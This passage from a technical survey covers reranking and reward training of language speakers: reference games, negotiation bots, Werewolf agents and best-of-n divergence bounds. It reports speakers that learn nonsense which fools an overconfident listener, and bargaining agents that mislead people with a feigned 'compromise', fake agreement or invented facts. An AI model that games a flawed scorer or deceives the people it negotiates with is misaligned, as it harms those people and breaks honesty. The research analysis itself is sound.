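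Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, show how serious such mistakes can become. They trained speakers to describe one of three pictures of simple coloured shapes, using only the probability that a fixed listener gave to the target. A speaker that could use any of about 51,000 word pieces succeeded 98% of the time with that listener, but only 36% of the time with another listener that had learned the same language from different examples. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. Only 1% of the word pieces the speaker used appeared in normal descriptions of the shapes.

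The problem came from the fixed listener's overconfidence. Although it was trained on sensible descriptions, it also interpreted nonsense with near certainty, and the speaker learned to produce nonsense that led to the right answer. Wang and colleagues largely solved this by averaging the predictions of 30 separately trained listeners. Their predictions were similar for ordinary descriptions but varied for strange ones, so nonsense no longer earned a high reward. The share of normal vocabulary rose to 48%.

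Wang and colleagues also tested restricting the vocabulary, which, like sampling from a frozen captioner, keeps most nonsense away from the listener. When the speaker could use only the 15 words and symbols used for the shapes, it scored 80% with the new listener, compared with 90% with the old listener on new games. Limiting the speaker to ordinary words therefore did not ensure that another listener would understand it equally well.

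### Whether freezing made the difference

After training with the fixed listener, the noisy channel beat the penalized fine-tuned speaker by 12 points with people. The two systems also had different inputs, so the frozen weights may not explain the gap. The rerankers received both pictures, while the fine-tuned speaker received only the target, because its captioning network had no input for a second picture and the researchers didn't add one. The distractor affected the speaker's rewards during training, but the speaker couldn't adapt its message to the distractor in a given game.

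Suppose the picture of the boy with the kite appears half the time beside one where he holds a ball, and half the time beside one where he flies the kite in the rain. "The boy is flying a kite" always works against the ball picture, but the listener has to guess against the rain picture. "It is a sunny day" always works against the rain picture, but the listener has to guess against the ball picture. A speaker that can't see the distractor wins 75% of games with either sentence, while a reranker that sees both pictures can win every time. This gap can appear even if neither system has drifted. The speaker could close it only by learning to mention both the kite and the weather.

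There were other differences too:

- Reward also changed the fine-tuned speaker's image-recognition network, while the rerankers' stayed fixed.
- The fine-tuned speaker had to learn which of 2,685 words to use at each position, a much harder search than choosing among 20 finished sentences. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest this as a reason for its low success even with its own listener.
- They list only one weight for the KL penalty, 0.1, so another setting might have done better.
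- People judged the rerankers and the fine-tuned speakers in separate sessions. The researchers grouped similar systems to stop annotators from adapting to one system's habits, but annotators in one session may have been more careful than those in another.

Some of the study's conclusions hold despite these problems. The rerankers and the plain captioner shared a session and a captioning network, so the noisy channel's eight-point gain is good evidence that selection helps people. Fine-tuning with the joint listener reduced human success from 78% to 69% with the penalty and 62% without it. The missing distractor can't explain this drop, because the fine-tuned speaker and the plain captioner both saw only the target. The separate sessions leave a little doubt, but a drop this large probably reflects real harm to the language. With the fixed listener, the penalized speaker reached 75%, too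 close to 78% to show harm.

The study cannot show how a fine-tuned speaker would have done if it had seen both pictures and trained against a good fixed listener.

### Later evidence from trained speakers

Several other studies trained a speaker's weights against a fixed listener and found that people understood the speaker better afterwards. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) used REINFORCE to train a captioner so that CLIP, an image-and-text matching network, could find the captioned picture among 100. The captioner still saw only the target picture. When people then tried to find the target among ten similar pictures, they succeeded 47.6% of the time with the trained captioner's captions and 36.2% with the original captioner's.

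Human-written captions scored only 42.8%, mainly because they came from the text attached to pictures on websites. One read "digital art selected for the #", a style the original captioner had learned to reproduce exactly. The trained captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars" for the same picture. After training, its similarity to the captions it had first learned from fell from 87 to 55 on a standard score. On another collection of pictures with plainer human captions, similarity rose from 28 to 36. A speaker can therefore become easier to understand as it moves away from its original language, if that language was a poor model of useful English. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (2018) had also found that people identified pictures more accurately when training gave more weight to a retrieval model's success.

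*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) tests a larger modern model as a speaker that can see the alternatives. The speaker was Molmo-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters that takes both pictures and text. It received a whole photograph with a box around one object and had to describe that object. A second copy of Molmo, which did not learn during the games, read the description and pointed at a spot in the photograph. The speaker was trained using REINFORCE with a KL penalty, and it received a reward when the spot fell inside the box.

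People found the right object 75.2% of the time using descriptions generated before training and 86.0% using those generated afterwards. The average description grew from 15.4 to 18.1 words. People's own descriptions averaged 3.4 words and succeeded 92.5% of the time. After training with a related reward, descriptions averaged 24.4 words and succeeded 85.0% of the time. One of these mentioned the red box, which was there only to show the speaker its target.

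Another reward, which favoured words that brought the listener's guess closer to the object, cut the average message to 4.4 words. This version did well with a separate machine listener, but people succeeded 73.9% of the time, slightly less often than with the untrained model. Wright and Suhr got better results by replacing the listener with one trained on recordings of where people look as they hear a description. The best of these speakers reached 80.0% success with an average of 9.5 words. The results of training therefore depended heavily on which listener supplied the reward and on what the reward favoured.

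Neither of these studies included a reranker, so they can't show whether selection would have done even better. They do show that updating a speaker's weights using reward can improve human understanding. The fine-tuned speakers in 2020 therefore failed because of their particular setup, not because training on reward must fail.

### The same listener used both ways

A fairer comparison would use the same listener and the same inputs, either to train a speaker or to rerank its messages. Luo and Shakhnarovich (2017) had already built both systems in *Comprehension-guided referring expressions*. Their speaker described one region of a photograph, given the region, its position and the whole photograph. They trained the listener on human descriptions to pick out the right region, then froze it.

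For reranking, the speaker wrote several descriptions, and the system chose the one with the highest value of

(average log probability per word) + γ × log p_listener

where γ sets how much the listener counts. For training, they added the listener's error to the speaker's usual loss from imitating human descriptions. They passed the speaker's word probabilities directly to the listener, in place of a finished sentence. This let them calculate how a change in each probability would affect the listener, without the trial and error of REINFORCE.

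Luo and Shakhnarovich report that both methods improved descriptions on several datasets. For one picture, both replaced "bird with green" with "blurry bird". Luo and Shakhnarovich kept human examples throughout training because they expected a speaker guided only by the listener to produce expressions that worked for the listener but not for people. Their results suggest that the two methods can be close alternatives when the speaker has the same information and keeps learning from human language. However, their training method differs from the reward training in the 2020 study, so their results don't show how much freezing contributed there.

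### Learning a model of the listener

*Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the noisy channel. Its speaker also writes several candidates and ranks them by its own probability multiplied by that of a listener model it has learned. However, the speaker isn't frozen, since it learns from both reward and correct captions throughout. The listener model's training also differs, because it learns directly from the real listener's choices by predicting which picture the listener will pick.

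Learning from the listener's choices can give more information than learning from reward when there are more than two pictures, because a loss doesn't identify which wrong picture the listener picked. With only two pictures, the reward and the choice carry the same information. Liu and colleagues also introduced the listener model gradually, because its early predictions are mostly noise.

In the harder training games, the speaker scored 83% when the listener model had no influence on the choice of message, 85% when it counted equally with the speaker's probability, and 88% when it dominated. Replacing the listener model with a copy of the real listener gave 87%, so the learned model worked about as well, although it predicted the real listener's choice only 89% of the time. These results show that selection can add to the gains of a speaker that is itself still learning. The listener was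 a machine and the speaker had only 200 words, so people might not benefit equally.

Other work has borrowed parts of the 2020 design without repeating its comparison. *Structural and Functional Decomposition for Personality Image Captioning in a Communication Game* (2020) adopted the separation between learning English and learning the task, but trained a GPT-2 model as both speaker and listener. *CoGen* (Gul and Artzi, 2024) also updated its model's weights, and found that the system's language became more human-like when it learned to speak and understand together from feedback in reference games. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (Ou, Krojer and Fried) kept the captioner's weights fixed, but used CLIP unchanged instead of learning a scorer from reward.

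The evidence that the noisy channel works with people therefore still comes mainly from one game with cartoon pictures and one small captioner. That captioner suited the method well because nearly everything it produced described the target, however poorly. Lazaridou and colleagues expected poor results from more general language models, whose samples might not fit the situation.

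## Scoring a message by the outcome of the whole conversation

In a reference game, the listener acts on one message and the reward follows immediately. The reward in a negotiation comes only when the two sides agree or give up, perhaps ten turns later, and depends on everything both of them wrote. A scorer for this kind of task has to judge each turn by what will probably come after it.

Suppose a seller is asking $100 for a bicycle and a buyer offers $70. The frozen speaker proposes "Deal", "I could do $90" and "No". A scorer that counts only what a turn earns immediately picks "Deal", which brings in $70 while the others bring in nothing. But "I could do $90" may lead to a sale at $85. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space*, call selection by immediate reward myopic.

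Scoring a message this way requires a value that researchers write as Q(s, a). Here s is the conversation so far, a is a candidate turn, and Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the speaker sends a and the conversation then runs to its end. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 may make later rewards count for slightly less. The value also depends on how the speaker's later turns are chosen. The speaker could keep writing as usual, or a scorer could keep picking the best candidate each time, and the systems below make different assumptions.

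### Playing the conversation out

The bargaining model of Lewis and colleagues estimates this value by simulation. Each player has private values for the books, hats and balls, worth 10 points in total, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The model had learned to predict both sides of human dialogues, so it can also stand in for the partner. At each turn the system does the following:

1. The model samples 10 possible turns.
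2. For each one, it writes the rest of the conversation five times, playing both sides.
3. For each ending, it predicts the final split of the items. The system multiplies its own points by the probability of that split, because players who report different splits both get zero.
4. The system averages the five results for each turn and sends the turn with the highest average.

Lewis and colleagues call these simulated endings rollouts. For example, accepting the current offer might be worth 5 points in every ending, while a counter-offer leads to endings worth 8, 8, 0, 8 and 6, where the zero is a breakdown. The counter-offer averages 6 points, so the system sends it. The imitation model on its own would often accept, because there are fewer ways to agree than to make a new proposal, so each particular sentence of agreement is more probable.

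Rollouts simulate the rest of the conversation by sampling messages from the model without selecting among candidates. The real system will select again at its next turn, so rollouts can undervalue a message that helps only if the speaker follows it up well.

The researchers compared rollouts with a version of the same model that they trained by reinforcement learning, and also used rollouts with the trained version. Scores are out of 10, and a failed negotiation scores zero.

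| System | Score against imitation model | Agreed | Score against people | Agreed | Score against people, agreed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Every method of pursuing reward helped when the opponent was the imitation model, and combining the methods helped most. With people as opponents, only the system that used rollouts alone did better than imitation. The combined system got excellent deals when people agreed to one, but they walked away so often that its overall score fell slightly below the imitation model's. Pairs of people bargaining with each other agreed 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points.

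The weakness of this method is that the simulated partner doesn't always behave as a person would. People often took zero points rather than give in to a stubborn opponent, and the model that supplied the simulated replies did this less often. In the example above, if one of the 8-point endings were another breakdown, the counter-offer would average 4.4 and accepting would be the better choice. The systems also tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked on the model but annoyed people.

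This comparison of selection with weight training is in some ways cleaner than the one in the 2020 picture game, because both methods began with the same speaker and gave it the same information. It is still uneven, because the reinforcement learning used 4,086 simulated conversations in total, while rollouts simulate 50 endings before every turn.

### Less typical human turns

Lewis and colleagues also measured how closely each system's preferences matched what people had written in the test dialogues. In both columns, a lower number means a closer match.

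| System | Perplexity | Average rank of the human turn |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.47 | 521.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.86 | 517.6 |
| Rollouts | – | 844.1 |
| Both | – | 859.8 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next word. A value of 5.47 means that, on average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely words. The table lists no perplexity for rollouts because they score whole turns, and those scores don't translate into a probability for each word.

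The rank is computed over whole turns. At each point in a conversation, a system ordered the 2,083 different human messages in the test set, and the rank is the position of the message the person actually sent. Random ordering would give an average rank of about 1,042. The imitation model placed the real message in about the top quarter, while rollouts did only moderately better than chance.

By this measure, selection moved the system's preferences much further from human habits than training its weights did. One likely reason is that training limited this drift by including one update from human dialogues after every four updates from reward. Selection had no similar limit, because the rollout score doesn't depend on how probable a turn is once the model has proposed it.

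However, people wrote all 2,083 messages, so a worse rank means that rollouts favored things a person could have said but usually wouldn't have said there. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this may reflect different strategic decisions rather than poorer language. The rank probably overstates how far the messages actually sent had moved, because the system in use chooses among only ten turns that the model has proposed, and many of the 2,083 messages would rarely be among them. Still, a preference applied at every turn can add up over a conversation.

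Some of the preferred turns were misleading. In one dialogue, only the hats were worth points to the combined system. It asked for the books as well, gave them up as a "compromise", and finished with all 10 points. The same system sometimes opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues think this happened because messages that opened this way usually came at the end of the human dialogues, where the partner rarely kept bargaining. The simulated partner would therefore tend to accept whatever followed "I agree".

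### Learning values from recorded negotiations

A scorer can learn from past human conversations instead of simulating the partner. In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) built a seller this way for CraigslistBargain, a collection of human negotiations over 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. The reward for a sale is 10 times the sale price divided by the list price, so a sale at 90% of the list price gives a reward of 9. A rejected offer gives a reward of −20.

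GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, generates the candidate turns. Verma and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the CraigslistBargain dialogues, in which people haggle over used goods such as furniture. They then used the task reward to train only the scorer, a small network that estimates Q from GPT-2's internal representation of the conversation and the candidate turn.

The recordings show what the seller wrote, how the buyer replied and how the negotiation ended. A seller's turn in the middle of a conversation earns nothing by itself, so training gives it a target based on the turns that could follow:

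target = r + γ × max Q̄(s′, aᵢ)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the conversation after the buyer's recorded reply, and the aᵢ are replies that the speaker might send next. Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the scorer, and the maximum is the highest value it gives to any of those replies. Training moves Q(s, a) toward the target. The formula for the target is a version of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action in terms of the value of the best next action.

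For example, a recorded seller of the $100 bicycle wrote "I could do $90", and the buyer asked for $85. There has been no sale yet, so r is 0. If the copy values three possible replies at 8.5, 8.7 and 3, then with γ = 1 the target for "I could do $90" is 8.7. If the buyer had rejected the offer, the conversation would have ended and the target would have been −20. Over many updates, the results of final turns come to affect the estimated values of the turns that led to them.

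The frozen speaker supplies the replies aᵢ in training as well as in conversation. The scorer has learned only from replies in the recordings, so its estimates for other strings can be far too high, and taking the maximum over every possible string would select those overestimated strings. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes how the error then spreads, because a system that picks an overestimated reply also uses its value in the next target, which makes the other estimates worse. Verma and colleagues limited the maximum to sampled proposals, using five sentences that GPT-2 had written in advance for each recorded turn.

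They tried two further precautions. One lowers the value of replies that don't appear in the recordings, and the other keeps proposed prices close to those in the data. All three versions performed similarly.

### Five sentences and five prices

In conversation, GPT-2 writes five sentences with a placeholder wherever a price should go. A separate procedure draws five prices between 70% and 100% of the previous offer, and the scorer rates all 25 combinations. Always sending the best one made the bot repetitive, so the system samples one with probability proportional to exp(Q). Since a tenth of the list price is worth one point of reward, a reply expected to lead to a sale at 90% of the list price is about 2.7 times as likely to be sent as one expected to lead to a sale at 80%.

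In earlier work, *Show, Price and Negotiate*, Parvaneh, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2019) give good reasons for separating prices from words: a network that treats prices as ordinary words doesn't learn what the numbers mean and tends to make inconsistent offers. But the separation makes CHAI harder to interpret as evidence about choosing messages, because the scorer picks a number as well as a sentence, the numbers don't come from the language model, and the experiments don't show how much each choice contributed.

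Verma and colleagues tested the bot on five simulated buyers, with 200 negotiations against each. Revenue is the average sale price as a fraction of the list price, counting a failed sale as zero.

| Seller | Sales completed | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, proposals only | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| CHAI, lower values for unseen replies | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| Retrieval system, rewarded for long conversations | 80.4% | 0.66 |
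| Lewis and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 0.28 |

Most of the improvement over GPT-2 came from completing more sales. When they made a sale, GPT-2 got about 64% of the list price and the simplest version of CHAI got about 79%. At GPT-2's prices, CHAI's completion rate would have brought revenue to about 0.52, so higher prices account for the rest of the increase to 0.65.

The retrieval system earned about as much as CHAI. It chooses a hand-designed move, such as a greeting or a counter-offer, then looks up a suitable sentence. The simulated buyers were based on the same family of systems. CHAI's advantages are that it needs no hand-designed moves and can answer questions about the item. Lewis and colleagues' rollouts would have been the closest comparison, but the test included only their imitation and reinforcement learning models.

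The bot made more money when the scorer's reward put less weight on getting a high price and more on avoiding rejections. In a smaller test of 50 negotiations per version, the bot completed 34% of sales and earned 0.29 when the scorer was rewarded only for price. With the standard reward, which includes a penalty for rejections, it completed 66% and earned 0.51. With a heavier penalty, it completed 90% and earned 0.68.

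Verma and colleagues then asked 16 people to negotiate twice with each of three bots and rate them out of 5.

| Bot | Fluency | Coherence | On topic | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, proposals only | 4.31 | 3.91 | 4.16 | 3.47 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 alone | 4.06 | 2.66 | 3.63 | 2.50 |
| Retrieval system, rewarded for price | 3.56 | 2.47 | 3.09 | 2.13 |

CHAI and GPT-2 have similar fluency scores, as expected, since GPT-2 writes the sentences for both. CHAI's gain in coherence is much larger. GPT-2 by itself made some absurd offers, such as $2,200 when a prospective tenant asked whether an apartment listed at $3,395 a month could go for $3,000. CHAI's scorer, trained only on sales, had apparently learned to avoid many such replies, which are bad for business. The study was small, though, and its retrieval system was a weaker version than the one in the earlier table, completing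 only 42.4% of sales in the simulated test.

CHAI also invented facts. While selling a piece of wireless equipment, it mentioned a small scratch and later denied that there was one. It told another buyer that a couch and love seat had cost $65 new, just after asking $66 for them. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does nothing to encourage truthfulness. GPT-2 alone also made things up, telling the prospective tenant that the rent included utilities, contrary to the advertisement. The language model therefore already produced false claims without the scorer, and scoring messages by sales did not specifically penalize those claims.

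### Asking for different strategies

Ten samples from a language model may differ in wording but all make the same move. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*. In 100 games, GPT-4 always reasoned correctly that it should choose at random, but it clearly favored rock.

The main test is a seven-player party game. Two players are Werewolves, who know each other and secretly eliminate someone each night. The other five are on the Villagers' side and try to identify the Werewolves. Each day everyone speaks once, often dishonestly, and then votes on whom to eliminate. A player who always opens with the same kind of statement is easy for the others to read.

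The language model, GPT-3.5, first sorts through the players' statements and guesses their roles. It then writes three candidate statements, one at a time. Each new request includes the earlier candidates and an instruction to write something "strategically different from existing ones". One Werewolf's candidates were to claim to be the Seer and accuse a particular player, to cast suspicion on two others, and to stay quiet and observe. Fourth and fifth candidates began to resemble earlier ones, at least by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning.

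These requests make the prompt part of the method. Each candidate changes the distribution the next one is drawn from, whereas Andreas and Klein drew 100 captions from one fixed distribution. With only three options, good coverage depends on the language model's ability to produce another strategy when asked.

A small network, the selection policy, receives the situation and the three candidates and gives each candidate a probability. It learns by playing, while GPT-3.5's weights stay fixed. The reward is mainly +100 for a win and −100 for a loss, with smaller rewards for events such as voting out a Werewolf. To keep the policy from adapting to one kind of partner, Xu and colleagues had it play alongside past versions of itself and alongside language models with set styles, such as a quiet follower or an aggressive accuser.

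Xu and colleagues' agent had the highest win rate as both Villagers and Werewolves in a tournament against four other designs, with 100 games for each pairing. When the agent played the Werewolves, Villagers played by the same agent won 30% of games, and those played by the other designs won between 16% and 27%. The runner-up also learned a policy from reward, but it chose from 13 fixed moves, such as "claim to be the Seer", and the language model then wrote a statement to match. The three-point gap is too small to show whether choosing finished statements is better than choosing moves.

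The policy selects votes and secret night actions as well as statements, so Xu and colleagues also tested it with fewer choices to make.

| What selects the action | Wins as Villagers | Wins as Werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Policy selects everything | 30% | 70% |
| Policy selects votes and night actions, but not statements | 28% | 66% |
| Language model selects among the candidates | 23% | 61% |
| Language model proposes a single action | 22% | 61% |

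Choosing what to say added only two points for Villagers and four for Werewolves, and the results had a reported spread of up to five points. Most of the gain came from better votes and night actions. The difference between the roles makes some sense, since a Villager can often just be honest while a Werewolf has to lie convincingly. Generating three varied candidates brought almost no benefit when the language model chose among them itself.

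The researchers recruited 160 people for a further test. The full agent played seven-player games with six people and won 52% of them, averaged over the two roles. A person in the agent's seat also won 52%, and a language model without the candidates and policy won 42%. With 100 games in each role, a ten-point gap is about the largest that chance could plausibly produce. People also knew which player was the machine and may have treated its statements differently.

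The policy was trained only with GPT-3.5, but it still worked when Xu and colleagues combined it with other language models. It raised GPT-4's win rate from 23% to 35%, LLaMA-7B's from 14% to 19% and ChatGLM-6B's from 11% to 21%. A scorer that reads ordinary sentences can be reused with a different language model, which is a practical advantage over training the language model itself.

### Guiding large models

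Rollouts are slow when a large language model has to write them. Chen and colleagues cite a dialogue test in which a search through simulated conversations needed 740 seconds per turn to work reasonably well. Their own system, SCOPE, uses the large model only to propose replies. An embedding model turns the conversation and each candidate reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. One small network, trained on recorded conversations, predicts how these numbers might change as the conversation continues, and another predicts the reward from them. SCOPE can then search many possible continuations without writing them out. Chen and colleagues report that it plans 70 times faster than a search that uses a language model as the simulated user. It also achieved higher total rewards when both methods had a realistic amount of time.

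Other systems estimate the value of something more abstract than a finished message. *DialogXpert* (2025) has a language model suggest moves from a fixed list, and a Q-network picks the one with the highest value. *Robust Critics* (2026) studies attacks spread over several turns and scores guesses about the user's intent with a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) replaces the single value with predictions of several user behaviors, which makes it easier to see why a turn scored well.

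In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) go beyond selecting messages by having GPT-4 revise its plan for what to say. They leave GPT-4's weights unchanged and train a small network on 2,500 simulated conversations to estimate how likely particular outcomes are if GPT-4 follows a given plan. In one test, GPT-4 tried to persuade a skeptical simulated donor to donate up to $2 to a children's charity. GPT-4 first planned to describe the charity's achievements. The network estimated a 58% chance that the donor would remain unconvinced, and GPT-4 changed its plan to offering financial reports and outside endorsements.

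The researchers also tested simpler versions, both on this task and in Avalon, a game of hidden roles similar to Werewolf.

| System | Avalon games won | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 21% | $0.54 |
| GPT-4 writes five plans and chooses one | 28% | $0.61 |
| GPT-4 revises its plan after seeing a single value | 25% | $0.53 |
| GPT-4 revises its plan after seeing likely outcomes | 47% | $0.87 |

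In the second row, GPT-4 itself chose the plan, and selection seems to have worked poorly. This fits the Werewolf study, where a language model also gained little from choosing among its own candidates. The second row doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have done if the system had sent the plan with the highest learned value.

Revision also gives weaker protection than selection against messages that GPT-4 would hardly ever propose on its own, because it adds the value network's predictions to the prompt. GPT-4's weights are still frozen, but the reference distribution changes at every turn.

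Hong and colleagues report that their method did far better than reinforcement learning, which reached an average donation of $0.36. The gap mostly reflects model size, since they applied reinforcement learning to GPT-2. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the results of negotiations earned more than twice the reward of much larger general-purpose models. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) uses rollouts to train a buyer model. For each reply, it simulates the rest of a CraigslistBargain negotiation several times, much as Lewis and colleagues did, and rewards the model according to the share of simulations that end in a successful deal.

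Keeping the weights frozen has a clearer advantage when the partner changes. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) studies repeated negotiations, in which an agent can learn about its opponent between rounds. It argues that methods that update the weights are less suitable for adapting during play. Before the speaker chooses its next message, a simulated opponent can incorporate what happened in the last round.

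## How far selection can move the language

A scorer can only choose among messages the frozen speaker has written, whether it relies on a model of the listener, task reward or simulated conversations. This limits how far selection can move the language, even if the scorer is poorly trained. The baseline for measuring that movement is the reference distribution, the probability of each possible message when the speaker writes without a scorer. This distribution depends on the speaker's weights, the prompt (including any conversation so far) and the sampling temperature.

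### A limit for any scorer

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, define a selection rule as any way of picking one of n independent samples. The rule can pick the highest-scoring sample, draw at random with a preference for high scores, or pick the worst sample. They ask how many samples a rule needs before its output closely imitates some target distribution. For language drift, the more useful question is how far any rule can move the output from the reference distribution when n is fixed.

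Suppose the speaker writes a certain kind of message, such as a garbled one, with probability p.

1. A single candidate is of some other kind with probability 1 − p.
2. The candidates are independent, so all n are of some other kind with probability (1 − p)^n.
3. The system can send a garbled message only if at least one candidate is garbled. It therefore does so with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^n.

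This limit is at most n × p, because the chance that at least one of n events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. The same argument applies to a single message, so selection cannot make any message more than n times as likely as it was under the reference distribution. The table gives the highest rate of a given kind of message that any scorer could produce.

| Rate in the speaker's own messages | n = 5 | n = 20 | n = 100 |
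|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |

If a frozen model produces a kind of garbled message with probability 0.001, selecting among 20 candidates can raise that kind's share of what the listener receives to at most 2%. The reward-trained translator in Lee and colleagues' study wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 sentences. Selection among 20 candidates could produce that rate only if the frozen translator already wrote "punk" in at least about 2.8% of such sentences.

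The limit gives much less protection against common faults. If one caption in ten contains a small error, a scorer that happened to rank those captions highest could cause one to be sent 88% of the time with n = 20 candidates. Selection can also make ordinary messages almost disappear. If the scorer ranks messages with a certain phrase lowest, the phrase is sent only when all n candidates contain it. With n = 20, a phrase in half of the speaker's messages could drop to about one in a million.

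The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n requires independent candidates. The Werewolf system's candidates were not independent, because each request for a statement included the earlier statements. The simpler limit still applies, but since p can differ between candidates, it becomes the sum of the three probabilities.

### Choosing the top score

If the system always sends the highest-scoring candidate, we can calculate its behavior exactly. Let F be the share of the speaker's messages that score no higher than a given message. A message with F = 0.9 is at the 90th percentile of the speaker's output. We assume for now that scores vary continuously, so no two candidates tie.

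A random candidate is equally likely to land at any percentile, so it lands below F with probability F. The best of n candidates lands below F only if all n do, which has probability F^n. The derivative of F^n gives the density at each percentile:

density = n × F^(n−1)

The density for a single candidate is 1 everywhere, so this expression is also the factor by which selection changes a message's probability. With n = 20, the very top messages become 20 times as likely, and those at the 95th percentile about 7.5 times as likely. Messages below roughly the 85th percentile become less likely, and one at the median becomes about 26,000 times less likely.

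The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the messages the system sends:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log F)

Integration by parts gives the remaining average, with each integral running from 0 to 1:

average of log F = ∫ n F^(n−1) log F dF = [F^n log F] − ∫ F^(n−1) dF = 0 − 1/n

Substituting this gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 20, the divergence is 3.00 − 0.95, or about 2.05 nats. Since e^2.05 is about 7.7, a typical message the system sends is nearly eight times as likely as it would be from the speaker alone. The divergence grows slowly with n, and reaching 10 nats in a single message would take about 60,000 candidates.

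No other selection rule can exceed this figure. If a set of messages makes up a share p of the speaker's output, no rule can send messages from that set more often than 1 − (1 − p)^n. Choosing the top score reaches this limit for every top share at once, such as the top 1% and the top 10%, so no rule can concentrate the probability on a smaller part of the speaker's output. The figure therefore also applies to the sentences of systems that choose partly at random, such as CHAI.

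### When the speaker repeats itself

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, although many papers on language models have treated it as exact. The paper also proves that the true value can be much lower when the speaker keeps producing the same messages.

Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The system sends the worse output only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the KL divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 2.05 nats at n = 20 and keeps rising without limit.

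In general, the probability of sending a message is F^n − G^n, where G is the share of the speaker's messages that score strictly lower. Beirami and colleagues show that if no message has a probability above δ, the formula for the KL divergence overstates it by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 20 this bound is 760δ, so the error is under 0.01 nats if no message has a probability above 1 in 100,000, which is realistic for long replies. Short captions repeat much more often. When they asked Gemma 9B, a language model from Google, for the capital of France, the KL formula was already loose at around 20 candidates.

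They also give a way to limit the divergence using the messages the system actually sends. For each message, it uses the probability p that the speaker gave to it:

log((1 − (1 − p)^n) / p)

The average negative log probability of the sent messages under the speaker is never below the true KL divergence. If the speaker gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the negative log probability of "Paris" is about 0.1 nats.

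*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the upper bound to cases in which different messages can have the same score. Such ties can limit how far selection moves the language without reducing task success. Suppose 5% of the speaker's captions mention the kite, and the scorer gives those captions 1 and all others 0. If the system picks the highest-scoring of 20 candidates and breaks ties at random, it sends a kite caption 64% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 1.29 nats. A scorer that also ranks the captions within each group sends kite captions just as often, but the divergence can reach 2.05 nats. If all kite captions work equally well, and so do all the others, the extra divergence doesn't improve task success.

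### A limited change can still be large

Nats are hard to interpret, so a second measure helps. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of messages. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same message.

For selection, the largest possible difference for a kind of message with probability p is

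1 − (1 − p)^n − p

With n = 20, the difference is greatest for about the top-scoring 14.6% of the speaker's messages, which make up 95.7% of the messages sent, a difference of 0.81. Mroueh gives the general formula for this maximum as (1/n)^(1/(n−1)) − (1/n)^(n/(n−1)), which is again exact without ties and otherwise an upper bound.

| Candidates | KL divergence, in nats | Total variation distance |
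|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.99 |

At a distance of 0.81, someone who knew the scores could tell from one message, with about 91% accuracy, whether it came from the speaker alone or from selection. Selection therefore gives the listener a very different mix of messages than the speaker alone would.

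Neither measure distinguishes good changes from bad ones. A shift toward clearer captions can have the same KL divergence as a shift toward misleading ones. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) emphasizes that when n is large, selection can still favor poor responses that a flawed scorer rates highly.

### Conversations

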